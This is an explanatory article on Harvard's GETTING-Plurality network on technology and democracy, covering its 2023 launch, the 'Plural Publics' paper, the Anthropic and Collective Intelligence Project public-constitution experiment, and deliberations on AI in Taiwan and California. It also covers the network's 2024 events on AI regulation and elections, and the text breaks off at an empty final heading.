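# The GETTING-Plurality seminars and convenings on AI at Harvard

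## The launch in 2023 and the ideas behind it

GETTING-Plurality is a research network on technology and democracy at Harvard University. The political theorist Danielle Allen leads it, and its members include philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, legal scholars and technologists. The name stands for Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. The members study how democracies should govern new technologies and how public bodies and communities could use them to govern better. Since 2023 the network has held webinars, workshops and larger gatherings, many of them about generative AI.

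The network's first home was the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, which supports ethics teaching and research across Harvard and had 79 fellows in 2022–23, according to its *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2023). Within the Center, the network belonged to the Justice, Health & Democracy Impact Initiative. This initiative, a program with Brown University's School of Public Health and the think tank New America, tries to turn academic research into policy. Allen, whose fields are political philosophy, ethics and public policy, had directed the Center since 2015.

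The founders stated their aims in the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*. They held that AI and decentralized social technologies had brought society to a "constitutional moment", with a chance to undo old injustices and concentrations of power and a risk of catastrophe at least as great as those of the twentieth century. They promised conceptual papers, policy guidance, workshops and teaching, and named four areas of focus:

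- the ethics and governance of generative foundation models;
- equitable ownership and governance with the help of digital tools;
- strategies for innovating with technology and governing it, across US agencies, multinational agencies and global regulators;
- "next-generation deliberation", i.e., new ways for citizens to reason together about public decisions.

The senior advisers, fellows and researchers named at the launch were Allison Stanger, Shlomit Wagman, the Microsoft economist Glen Weyl and the security technologist Bruce Schneier. The nine outside partners were the Plurality Institute, RadicalxChange, new_publics, the UMass Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Microsoft Research, the Council for Responsible Social Media, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Open Society University Network and the Digital Humanism Initiative. Microsoft Research was the only partner that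 belonged to a large technology company.

The network launched on 19 March 2023. Weyl, Jain and colleagues (2023) wrote that day in *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory* that the Safra Center was "today launching" it. They edited the post three days later, so the phrase could have been added after the 19th. But a link in Microsoft Research's *Plural Publics* shows that the network's website had a paper filed under 18 March, which is roughly consistent with a launch the next day.

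### Plurality, generative models and decentralized technology

Plurality is the view that technology should support cooperation among people and groups who differ. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed the concept with Weyl and the RadicalxChange community, according to Microsoft Research's *Plurality, Tokyo & Taipei* (2023), and in early 2023 Tang and Weyl were writing a book about it. The word contrasts with "singularity", the supposed point at which one general machine intelligence leaves humanity behind. It is also a pun, since "digital" and "plural" share the same characters in traditional Mandarin. The founders of the Harvard network also applied the idea to intelligence itself. They argued that human intelligence, and possibly artificial intelligence, is plural, so technology designed around one measure of intelligence rests on a mistaken premise.

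In 2023, the network used the term "generative foundation model" for a large model, such as GPT-4, that produces text or images and that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers train a language model of this kind on huge numbers of books, papers, web pages and computer programs, and it learns to predict what is most likely to come next in a sequence. The same model can then write an essay, summarize a contract or look for errors in a program.

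Decentralized technologies are systems that no single operator controls. A blockchain, for example, is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a federated social network such as Mastodon runs on many independent servers that exchange messages. *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* (Allen, Frankel et al., 2023) grouped these with federated learning, which trains models without gathering all the data in one place, because all are meant to counter the concentration of power in digital technology. Siddarth and Weyl also co-wrote the paper, which the Ash Center's policy brief *Putting Flourishing First* later called the network's "foundational white paper".

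The white paper also uses the term "constitutional moment" more broadly than the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman, who applied it to episodes of higher lawmaking in US history. Allen and colleagues use it for deep changes in political institutions, civil society, economic organization, the state, or the common understanding of any of these, whether or not anyone amends a written constitution. Their example is social media. The American founders expected distance to moderate extreme opinion, because scattered citizens would have to work through elected representatives to be heard. Now that people with extreme views can find each other and coordinate online, distance no longer has this moderating effect, and some other institution has to provide it.

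The case for putting blockchains in the same class is weaker, and the paper anticipates that many readers will doubt it. It points to practices that blockchains might replace, such as property titles, notaries and government identity papers. It also concedes that there has been a great deal of fraud. More than 46,000 people reported losing over $1 billion to cryptocurrency scams between January 2021 and March 2022, and the exchange FTX had just collapsed for lack of basic accounting controls. Some of the paper's evidence that blockchains are transformative is thin. Its claim that they process more transactions than credit cards rests on a single news item comparing Ethereum with Visa. These doubts still leave a conditional argument, that if such systems spread, the quality of their governance will decide whether they do good or harm.

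### Preparation, 2020–2022

Several of the founders had worked together for more than a year before the launch. The Center had run a Covid-19 task force, and Allen later co-wrote *Lessons from the Covid War*, an investigative report on the pandemic response. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021) is the clearest forerunner of GETTING-Plurality's work on AI. The Center's Impact Initiative published this discussion paper jointly with Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy in December 2021, and Allen and Weyl were among its seven authors.

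Siddarth and colleagues criticized what they called "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the leading companies then funded and imagined it. They found that the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory shared a commitment to matching and surpassing human intelligence, and to doing so with machines that act autonomously. They argued that centralization follows from these commitments, because if developers measure success by how much a system does without people, the best result has the most resources inside the machine and the fewest people around it. They used GPT-3 as an example. By their account, Microsoft had in one year put $1 billion into its development through OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. They compared this ratio of capital to people with that of the Soviet planning agency in 1975.

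The paper's economic argument is less secure than its argument about power. The paper cited an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in US wage inequality since the 1970s, but acknowledged that this automation grew out of an earlier robotics tradition and did not use the tools people now call AI. Extending the estimate to language models is therefore an inference from earlier labor-replacing technology. As an alternative, the paper recommended research that extends human cooperation, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy projects as models.

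In May 2022 Weyl, Puja Ohlhaver and Vitalik Buterin posted "Decentralized Society", which brought the same interest in social relations to blockchains. Blockchain tokens are usually bought and sold, but they considered tokens that a holder cannot transfer, which could therefore record credentials and memberships. By the autumn Microsoft Research had a group working on related questions. In *Introducing the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory*, Siddarth and Weyl listed the Safra Center as a partner that would help create an ethics of decentralized technology. They cited Taiwan as proof that such tools could work nationally and partly credited the tools for its performance during the pandemic, but did not separate the effect of the software from that of other policies.

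The last preparatory event was the International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy, held at Harvard Kennedy School on 7 and 8 December 2022. Schneier organized it with Judith Donath, Henry Farrell, Beth Noveck, Ada Palmer and Jamie Susskind. The Kennedy School's Ash Center and Belfer Center and the Ford Foundation sponsored it, according to IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2022* (2022); it was not a Safra Center event. The workshop counts only as preparation because no event under the GETTING-Plurality name is on record from that year. Schneier became one of the network's named members, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had speakers at the workshop, became one of its partners.

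*Recreating Democracy* (Schneier, 2022) describes a meeting of forty-eight people, with eight ninety-minute panels in which each person spoke for ten minutes and discussion took up the rest. Schneier asked them to imagine founding a country with no precedents. In a dispute that bears directly on plurality, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that people already live under badly designed optimization systems, the market above all, and should learn to optimize for several goals at once. The political philosopher Rob Reich objected that democracy has no goal to optimize, because its purpose is to referee disagreement among people whose goals differ. Schneier also noted that some participants wondered why a meeting about democracy spent so much time on AI, a technology that learns from past patterns and is in that sense "conservative by definition".

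Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project spoke on generative AI in a week when the technology world was talking about ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Democracy @ iWORD 2022* focuses on the commons of freely shared knowledge, such as Wikipedia and open-source software, on which developers train their models. Models could enlarge that commons by making text and code easier to produce, but they could also degrade it. That Monday, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow had banned ChatGPT answers because plausible but often wrong replies were arriving faster than volunteers could check them. If writers and programmers then restricted access to their work, later models would be trained increasingly on the output of earlier ones. Huang also worried that a few researchers were deciding what widely used models would and would not output. Her proposed remedies included citizens' assemblies to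 suggest content policies for particular models, an idea close to the alignment assemblies that her organization later promoted.

### The Plural Technology Collaboratory

The project Microsoft announced on 19 March 2023 relaunched the decentralized-technology group under a new name. Weyl and colleagues said the reason was generative foundation models, which they expected to become a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. They also expected deception to become cheaper and better as machines grew harder to tell from people. The Collaboratory would therefore develop "plural technologies" to protect social diversity and cooperation during this change. Besides the Safra Center, its partners included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Plurality Institute, a research center at Berkeley, the accounting firm EY, the investment firm Haun Ventures and Protocol Labs, a developer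 of decentralized storage.

The research plan had five parts: verifying where content comes from and who made it; paying creators for their data; using models in ways that suit different social settings; supporting deliberation and self-government; and spreading computation across many machines instead of a few data centers. Weyl and colleagues described only a loose tie to Harvard, calling GETTING-Plurality an "allied" initiative and mentioning Allen in connection with a consortium on more flexible ways of recording what students have learned. The earlier group had made ethics one of its five themes, to be worked on with the Safra Center, but the new plan has no separate heading for it.

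The tie was closer in personnel. Weyl belonged to both bodies, and the Collective Intelligence Project and the Plurality Institute were partners of both. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and also employed people who wrote some of the network's first papers on what generative models might damage. The writers disclosed their affiliations, and *How AI Fails Us* had criticized Microsoft's investment, so the connection did not prevent criticism. But it gives readers reason to examine which remedies the writers favored.

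### "Plural Publics"

The network's paper from the week of the launch, *Plural Publics*, is an example. Jain, Siddarth and Weyl (2023) wrote it from Microsoft Research and the Collective Intelligence Project, and the Center's Impact Initiative published it. The paper is about context, which it defines as background information that is approximately common knowledge. Strictly, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When someone makes an ironic remark among old friends, for instance, each friend knows that it is ironic and trusts the others to know it too, so nobody has to explain.

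The internet had weakened context well before generative models arrived. People online address larger, less familiar audiences and cannot tell what those audiences already know. Their words also easily reach readers who lack the background, an effect scholars call context collapse. Jain and colleagues argued that generative models would make both problems worse. The models can fill communication networks with persuasive text at very low cost, and can take information from one setting and recombine it for use in another. In the paper's sharpest example, criminals were already cloning voices from clips people had posted online and telephoning their relatives to ask for money.

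The paper drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, for whom most worries about privacy are really about "contextual integrity", meaning whether information stays within the setting for which the speaker meant it. It argued that most privacy law and cryptography sorts facts into private and public and has no place for what a group shares internally but keeps from outsiders. Yet political association happens in that middle ground. Following Tocqueville and Arendt, the paper observed that authoritarian rulers can tolerate isolated individuals who keep secrets, but fear people coordinating out of the state's sight. It therefore called for many "publics", a term taken from John Dewey and used for digital channels whose members can be confident of the context they share.

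They proposed to build these from five existing kinds of tool:

- Group chats give members a shared setting, but anyone can forward a screenshot, and nobody can be sure who has read what.
- Deniable messages convince only the intended recipient that they are genuine. With a "designated verifier" signature, the recipient could have forged the same signature, so showing it to a third party proves nothing. Disappearing messages limit context in time.
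- Distributed ledgers such as blockchains create something like common knowledge among the machines that maintain them. Whether the people operating those machines share it is a separate question, and current ledgers are too slow, costly and exposed.
- Identity certificates let people prove cryptographically that they belong to a context. Thieves can steal the keys, though several independent attestations together are harder to fake.
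- End-to-end encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages, provided the group has a reliable record of who its members are.

Combined, these techniques could let two people confirm each other's identity through a secret they had established earlier, which would defeat a cloned voice. This is the paper's most persuasive application because it needs only two willing parties. Deniability depends much more on outsiders, since it protects a speaker only if the public has learned to disbelieve unverified leaks. The paper partly acknowledges this in a footnote, which suggests that generative models might help by eroding trust in anything without proof. But a society that discounts every unproven screenshot would also discount genuine evidence of wrongdoing.

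Jain and colleagues did not claim that the tools were necessary or sufficient. They warned that criminal groups also need protected contexts, and that people with less technical skill could be harmed if the tools did not work as they expected. They left open how to measure the context a newcomer needs, how much common knowledge people will want once artificial agents join their conversations, and how overlapping publics could exchange information without leaking it. The paper reports no trial of any combination of the tools. In the companion post *Plural Publics*, Jain, Easterbrook and Weyl promised that the Collaboratory would start building integrated tools within months, drawing on U-Prove, a Microsoft system for proving facts about oneself without being tracked.

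### The move to the Ash Center

Allen's directorship of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics ended a few months after the launch. She signed her farewell letter in June 2023, and the political theorist Eric Beerbohm succeeded her on 1 July. The network moved with Allen to the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which she directs at the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, part of Harvard Kennedy School and one of the sponsors of Schneier's workshop.

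The date of this move is less certain than the launch date. According to the Ash Center, Allison Stanger became the network's co-director in February 2024, and by 2025 the GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) was writing to the National Science Foundation on the Allen Lab's letterhead. The Ash Center also added the early papers, including "Plural Publics," to its online library, although the Safra Center's initiative had published them first.

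## The November 2023 summit and public input into AI

According to the Ash Center's *Summit on AI and Democracy*, the GETTING-Plurality network, part of the Allen Lab at Harvard Kennedy School, hosted the summit on 7 November 2023. The program combined "lightning" talks with breakout groups and had three themes: the problems and opportunities that AI creates for democracy, and how to govern AI; ways to give the public more say in how companies develop AI; and new tools that might help democracy, plurality and collective intelligence.

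The Ash Center listed 25 presenters by name, without affiliations. Most of them held well-known posts:

- Microsoft: Glen Weyl, Shrey Jain, Madeleine Daepp and Amy Larsen.
- Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: Deep Ganguli.
- The Collective Intelligence Project: Divya Siddarth.
- Harvard: Danielle Allen, Eric Beerbohm, Archon Fung, Bruce Schneier and Jonathan Zittrain.
- Other universities: Hélène Landemore (Yale), Tina Eliassi-Rad and Beth Noveck (Northeastern), Allison Stanger (Middlebury), Wes Chow (MIT), Luke Thorburn (King's College London) and Seth Lazar (Australian National University).

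The other seven were Aviv Ovadya, Puja Ohlhaver, Kasia Sitkiewicz, Vivian Chen, Kinney Salesne, Nick Pyati and Alex Pascal. Noveck, who also served as New Jersey's chief innovation officer, had the clearest link to government.

Lazar's laboratory announced on 16 November that he had presented at a "Plurality Institute Summit". This was probably the same event, because Danielle Allen hosted it at Harvard, according to *Harvard Plurality Institute Summit* (Lazar, 2023), and the Plurality Institute was one of the network's partners. But the post does not date the event, so it could have been a second gathering that month.

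The Ash Center's record doesn't include the texts of the talks, so the presenters' publications are the best guide to what they thought at the time. Jain and Weyl had set out their ideas on protecting context in "Plural Publics" that spring. Three weeks before the summit, Anthropic had published an experiment on the second theme, in which Ganguli's and Siddarth's organizations trained a language model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on.

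### The experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project

The experiment was an alignment assembly, a structured public consultation meant to guide how companies build AI or how governments regulate it. The Collective Intelligence Project had already run a looser consultation with Audrey Tang for the second Summit for Democracy, which anyone could join online. Its *Share your views on Generative AI* warned that the result could not be fully representative. For the new experiment, the organizers wanted a more representative sample and a model that would learn from the answers.

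Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, made this practical. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, an AI judge picks the answer that better fits a principle, and training makes such answers more likely. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explained that the method was attractive because, if written principles steer a model directly, the public can write them.

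*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) described each stage. Its first author, Saffron Huang, had proposed citizens' assemblies on content policy at the 2022 workshop, and Siddarth and Ganguli were co-authors. A survey company recruited about 1,000 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not track. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure could equally suggest that the filter excluded a large and distinctive part of the public.

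The exact size of the sample is unclear. Huang and colleagues report 1,002 people, but the two opinion groups they later identified total 1,094 (708 and 386). Their average of 34 votes per person also fits the larger number better.

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on one another's short statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Each person could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. The researchers supplied 21 examples of suitable statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

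Moderators then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training on principles could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. They reworded and kept statements where they could. They still removed about three quarters of them, which gave the moderators considerable influence over the result.

To choose among the rest, the researchers did not simply count votes. Polis software sorted participants into two groups, A and B, whose members tended to vote alike. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees:

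GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and low support in either group pulls it down. If 95% of the larger group (708 participants) and 40% of the smaller one (386) agree with a statement, it has the support of about 76% of all participants but scores only 0.38. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so even a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly failed.

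*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step toward more democratic AI but criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description doesn't quite fit the scoring, since the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. But the scoring protects only groups that the software detects. People with a disability, for instance, might share a strong objection but be spread across groups A and B, where their votes would hardly affect either percentage.

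The team based the cutoff on Anthropic's constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. Two people independently split the public statements into separate ideas, and the team took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. This was meant to make the two lists comparable and training more likely to work. Three people merged similar statements by hand. Finally, the team turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

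About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than forbade bad behavior.

### What the comparison of models found

The researchers trained one model on each constitution, using the same data, settings and number of training steps. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine categories, with a comparatively large difference for disability.

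Human raters also compared the models in conversation, with 500 comparisons for each pair, and found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the standard model led by 22 points to 0 on a chess-style rating scale, a difference that was only just statistically significant. However, the paper's table labels the same score "harmfulness", which leaves it unclear whether a higher score is better. Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent on both measures, which slightly favors the public model if a higher score means less harm.

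Oddly, the model trained on the public's rules matched Americans' political opinions less closely than the standard model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give a political opinion. It answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the standard model refused to answer.

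These results show that changing the constitution changed the model. They are weaker evidence that the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers did not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution. Participants also did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict. The researchers left these trade-offs, which are usually the hard part of politics, to the model.

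It is also doubtful whether this was deliberation, because participants voted on a few dozen statements each and could add their own, but did not argue with one another. Huang and colleagues recommended more time for that stage in future. GETTING-Plurality has no documented role in the experiment. Its connection was personal, chiefly through Siddarth, who had co-written the network's white paper.

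### Taiwan's deliberation of March 2024

*Minister Tang was Invited to Deliver a Speech*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, lists GETTING-Plurality as a partner in the country's alignment assemblies, along with the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI. Tang, then digital minister and later a guest on the network's autumn 2024 panel, recorded the speech for the third Summit for Democracy in Seoul on 18 March 2024. The text of the speech, *Summit for Democracy*, also lists Anthropic and the GovLab, Noveck's research group, as partners.

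Five days later, 447 citizens met online in small groups to discuss how AI could help against false information, deepfakes and forged media. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four questions. The first was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or government supervision. The others were how large platforms should use AI to analyze new threats to reliable information, help users maintain its integrity, and raise standards. Three of the four questions set by the organizers thus presupposed that platforms should use AI for this purpose, though participants could presumably object in discussion.

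Tang had spoken of inviting "hundreds of thousands" of people. The Stanford account does not explain how the organizers arrived at 447 participants, and without knowing how they were selected, nobody can judge how well they represented Taiwan. The account also reports no votes, recommendations or subsequent policy. It is good evidence that a national government can hold a consultation on AI in this form, but it does not show what the citizens changed.

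In the speech, given before the citizens met, Tang listed several proposals already under consideration, including labels for AI content, digital signatures for advertisers and citizen oversight of fact-checking. If Taiwan later adopted one of these, that alone would not show that the deliberation was the reason.

The network's contribution is equally hard to establish. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab names three organizers for 23 March: the ministry, the Lab and an institute at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. GETTING-Plurality is not among them. It was a declared partner in the wider program, but neither the ministry nor Tang said what it did, so it may have given advice or only lent its name.

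### The objection to deliberation by selected citizens

Some scholars think consultations of this kind start from the wrong idea of democracy. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han (2025) criticize research that treats democracy mainly as reasoned discussion among randomly chosen citizens. Henry Farrell has ties to the network, having helped Schneier organize the 2022 workshop. Landemore, one of the summit's presenters, is among the scholars they discuss.

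Farrell and Han argue that a party accepts losing an election because it has a reasonable prospect of winning later and can bargain in the meantime. Parties, unions, churches and movements make such bargains possible because they last, they command loyalty, and their members learn over years what they can and cannot give up. An assembly of strangers who talk for a weekend has none of these features. Farrell and Han also doubt that people bring ready-made opinions to politics. They think people mostly form their opinions inside groups, so a method that samples individuals misses how political views develop.

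In one of their examples, American doctors, patients and donor families argued for a decade over the algorithm that determines who receives a donated kidney. Each side had something at stake, and they kept meeting. They reached a compromise that most of them could accept, though it did not please everyone.

The objection applies strongly to the Anthropic experiment. The company decided whether to seek public input, whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Participants took part separately through a website, and afterward they had no organization and no way to pressure Anthropic if it ignored them.

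The opposing argument is that organized groups represent only the people who organize. In Farrell and Han's summary, Landemore argues that a large and diverse random sample can stand in for the whole public, draw on what its members know and avoid some of the polarization of ordinary politics. Landemore has also speculated that AI could help run enough assemblies for a large part of the population to take part in one. Huang and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, add that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure, one that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage.

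Farrell and Han admit that they draw the contrast more sharply than the real differences warrant, and they allow citizen juries an "important subsidiary role". They also acknowledge that lasting groups can turn against democracy, as civic associations did in Weimar Germany. One difficulty with applying the kidney example to AI is that companies replace their models far more often than once a decade.

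The objection is therefore sound against assemblies meant to replace politics, but the consultations in the United States and Taiwan were hardly that. It doesn't rule out assemblies that advise an elected government, as long as someone with power has to answer for what happens to the advice.

### California's program and the law of 2026

California has gone furthest in connecting such consultations to government. Its Engaged California program follows Taiwan's example, and California Local's *Engaged California Aims for ‘Rough Consensus’* (2025) credited Tang with bringing the approach to the state. The first pilot, in 2025, asked residents about recovery from the Los Angeles fires and led to 19 recommendations. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, saw it as evidence for state-led public engagement, though he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, which helps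 develop the program. A second pilot drew more than 2,500 ideas from about 1,450 state employees.

The third consultation was about AI. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) invited every Californian to describe how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do. The online questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and smaller live discussions followed. The Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explained that people could volunteer for these discussions when they filled in the questionnaire. The state promised that the groups would reflect its workforce, but it could choose only from the volunteers.

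The organizers also used a language model to read the answers. Government Technology reported that it let staff ask questions about the comments in plain language and helped sort them for the final report. In 2023, three researchers had merged similar statements by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. A language model can handle far more text, but its groupings need the same kind of checking, because whoever defines the categories influences which themes look popular.

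Engaged California's *What we heard* reports just over 2,700 participants, in a state of nearly 40 million people. The governor announced the findings on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reported that the themes with the most support were making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. The state had asked for views on jobs, but none of these themes is specifically about jobs. Participants may have widened the agenda themselves, which would count in the method's favor.

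By then the governor had signed Assembly Bill 2103, on 19 September 2026, after a final Assembly vote of 79 to 0. The law establishes Engaged California by statute from 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) defines deliberation as structured dialogue that produces "actionable recommendations". Only the leaders of the two legislative chambers and the secretary of government operations may choose topics. The state must seek a diverse group of participants, but the law does not require random selection. A deliberation goes ahead only if the legislature funds the program, another state body pays from its own budget, or the governor has proclaimed an emergency.

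Successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) show that legislators tightened the bill's rules on outside money. The original version let the office accept funds from partner organizations without restricting their role, but the final law bars outside funders from choosing topics or taking part. The restriction matters because some supporters have an interest in the field. Project Liberty, which works on deliberative platforms, wrote in favor of the bill, and its institute is one of the program's design partners. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) recorded no opposition to the bill.

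Governor Newsom's office did not name GETTING-Plurality among its partners, although the Ash Center has published a commentary on the law. The statute requires the Office of Data and Innovation to tell the legislature's budget committee each year what participants recommended, whether the state acted on earlier recommendations, and whether doing so helped with the problem. But no agency has to adopt a recommendation or give reasons for rejecting it.

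## Elections, regulation and corporate power in the 2024 public events

In 2024 GETTING-Plurality held public events on how governments should regulate AI, what AI would do to that year's elections, and who gains from the way companies develop it. The conference on who gains took place on 8 May, but the other two events have no exact date. The Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024) places the elections webinar in May as well, so it is unclear which of the two came first. The Ash Center did not date the session on regulation, but it was probably the earliest of the three. Its paper came out as a preprint in January, and the center seems to have posted the session's recording before that of the elections webinar.

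### "A Roadmap for Governing AI"

Danielle Allen presented *A Roadmap for Governing AI* online, and the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich commented, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality — “A Roadmap for Governing AI”*. In the paper, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) objected that governments mostly treated AI as a list of harms to prevent or punish. They wanted governments to also decide what the technology was for, and to invest heavily in public goods, public staff and democracy.

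They start from power-sharing liberalism, a political philosophy that Allen had set out in a book the year before. Liberals have usually focused mostly on negative liberties, or freedom from interference with one's body, property, conscience or speech. Allen gives equal weight to positive liberties, such as the rights to vote, run for office and help shape the rules one lives under. On this view, a just society needs political equality and inclusive institutions, and its members need the material and social means to take part.

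The paper applies this to technology in four propositions. Technology should advance human flourishing. Flourishing requires individual autonomy. Autonomy requires democratic governance, because people live under shared rules and are fully self-governing only if they help make those rules. Autonomy also requires an economy that gives people a productive role and some power within it.

The step from autonomy to democracy is the most open to dispute, and Allen and colleagues concede that it is a problem for non-democratic states. This matters because they also wanted a global accord, which would presumably have to include China. They kept the proposed accord narrow, limiting it to bans on the first use of generative foundation models against civilians or digital infrastructure and on the unregulated release of open-source models.

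They also distinguished two kinds of risk that regulators tend to treat as one. Suppose a court uses software to help decide who gets bail. If the developers trained it on racially biased data, its recommendations will repeat the bias, which is a "capability risk". If judges come to defer to the software, the public may lose respect for the court. This is an "interaction risk", which checking the software alone would miss because it could arise even with accurate software.

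The paper assigns governments six tasks:

- **Blocking harm.** Existing agencies would enforce consumer, labor and anti-discrimination law, and a new AI regulatory body would coordinate them.
- **Keeping control of new capabilities.** The regulatory body would license laboratories whose research might produce new capabilities, and set conditions for releasing their models. The government would also buy its own computing power to test models independently.
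- **Blocking bad actors.** Governments and developers would invest in security testing and in tools for authenticating content, and would share information about incidents across borders.
- **Steering toward public goods.** Public money would support useful research that companies have little commercial reason to do.
- **Building a workforce.** Universities with many science and engineering graduates would expect them to spend part of their careers in national service, and public AI teams would include people trained in ethics.
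- **Strengthening democracy.** Elections would use ranked-choice or approval voting and nonpartisan primaries, and governments would add digital tools for public participation.

Allen and colleagues hoped that this division of labor would settle the dispute between people worried about present harms, such as biased software, and people worried about future catastrophe. They called the dispute an organizational problem, which governments could solve by giving each concern to a different agency. This answers the claim that the two concerns are incompatible, but they would still compete, since a legislature has to divide money and attention among its agencies.

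Much of the plan built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required companies with large computing resources to register with the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The licensing proposal also fits poorly with the paper's complaint that a handful of executives and investors control the technology. Large companies can afford a license more easily than small ones, and limits on open-source release would weaken a source of competition. The paper disclosed that Microsoft was among the network's funders.

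The Ash Center released the session as a video, without a written account of Reich's comments. But at the 2022 workshop, he argued that democracy has no goal to optimize because it is a way to referee among people with different goals. That argument bears on the first proposition, since a government that declares a purpose for technology has arguably already taken a side. Allen and colleagues could reply that self-government is core to their idea of flourishing, which leaves citizens to choose the rest. Yet they also ask governments to steer toward social connectedness and economic integration, and voters may reasonably disagree about both.

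### The elections webinar

GETTING-Plurality hosted "AI and the 2024 Elections" with the MIT Media Lab's Connection Science program. At least 64 countries, with about 49% of the world's population, were due to vote that year. The Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024) sets out the arguments of the three speakers: Allen, Stanford election-law scholar Nate Persily, and MIT computational scientist Sandy Pentland.

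Allen believed people could now generate false material much faster than fact-checkers could deal with it, and she expected this to strain electoral systems around the world. She recommended identifying trusted sources early, presuming that media is fictitious, and teaching digital skills to the public.

She also thought that much of AI's political power lay in campaigns to discourage people from voting. She proposed universal voting, usually understood as a legal duty to take part, under which such campaigns would have much less effect. She also favored replacing plurality voting (unrelated to the network's name), in which the candidate with the most votes wins, with ranked-choice voting. In that system, voters rank the candidates. Officials eliminate the last-placed candidate, pass those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. A candidate who may need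 second choices from a rival's supporters has a reason not to insult them, but this incentive is weak where only two candidates have a serious chance, as in most US general elections.

Persily expected AI itself to have less effect. He argued that it amplifies the ability of good and bad actors to pursue the goals they already had. He thought election infrastructure was becoming more vulnerable. But deepfakes were still rare, and heavy media coverage could make them seem common, which led him to call AI panic "itself a democracy problem". People who expect fakes everywhere may stop believing authentic material. He thought social causes contributed more than AI to democracy's troubles in the United States and elsewhere.

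Pentland thought the basic problem was that people online do not know whom they are dealing with. He wanted users to remain anonymous while someone verified that each was a real human, and he and Allen both cited Taiwan as a model. He also pointed to cryptocurrency exchanges, which require identification and keep it confidential. Pentland wanted both complete anonymity and the ability to track down wrongdoers, but these aims conflict. Investigators can trace an account only if someone holds a record linking it to its owner, and a government could demand that record or a thief could steal it.

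The clearest disagreement is between Allen, who advises people to presume that media is fictitious, and Persily, who fears that habit. Applied strictly, Allen's advice would discredit genuine recordings too, as with the deniable messages in "Plural Publics". Allen's other recommendation reduces the problem, because voters can accept a recording once a source they trust has confirmed it. But this helps only voters who share some trusted sources, and in a polarized country many do not.

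### What happened in 2024 and 2026

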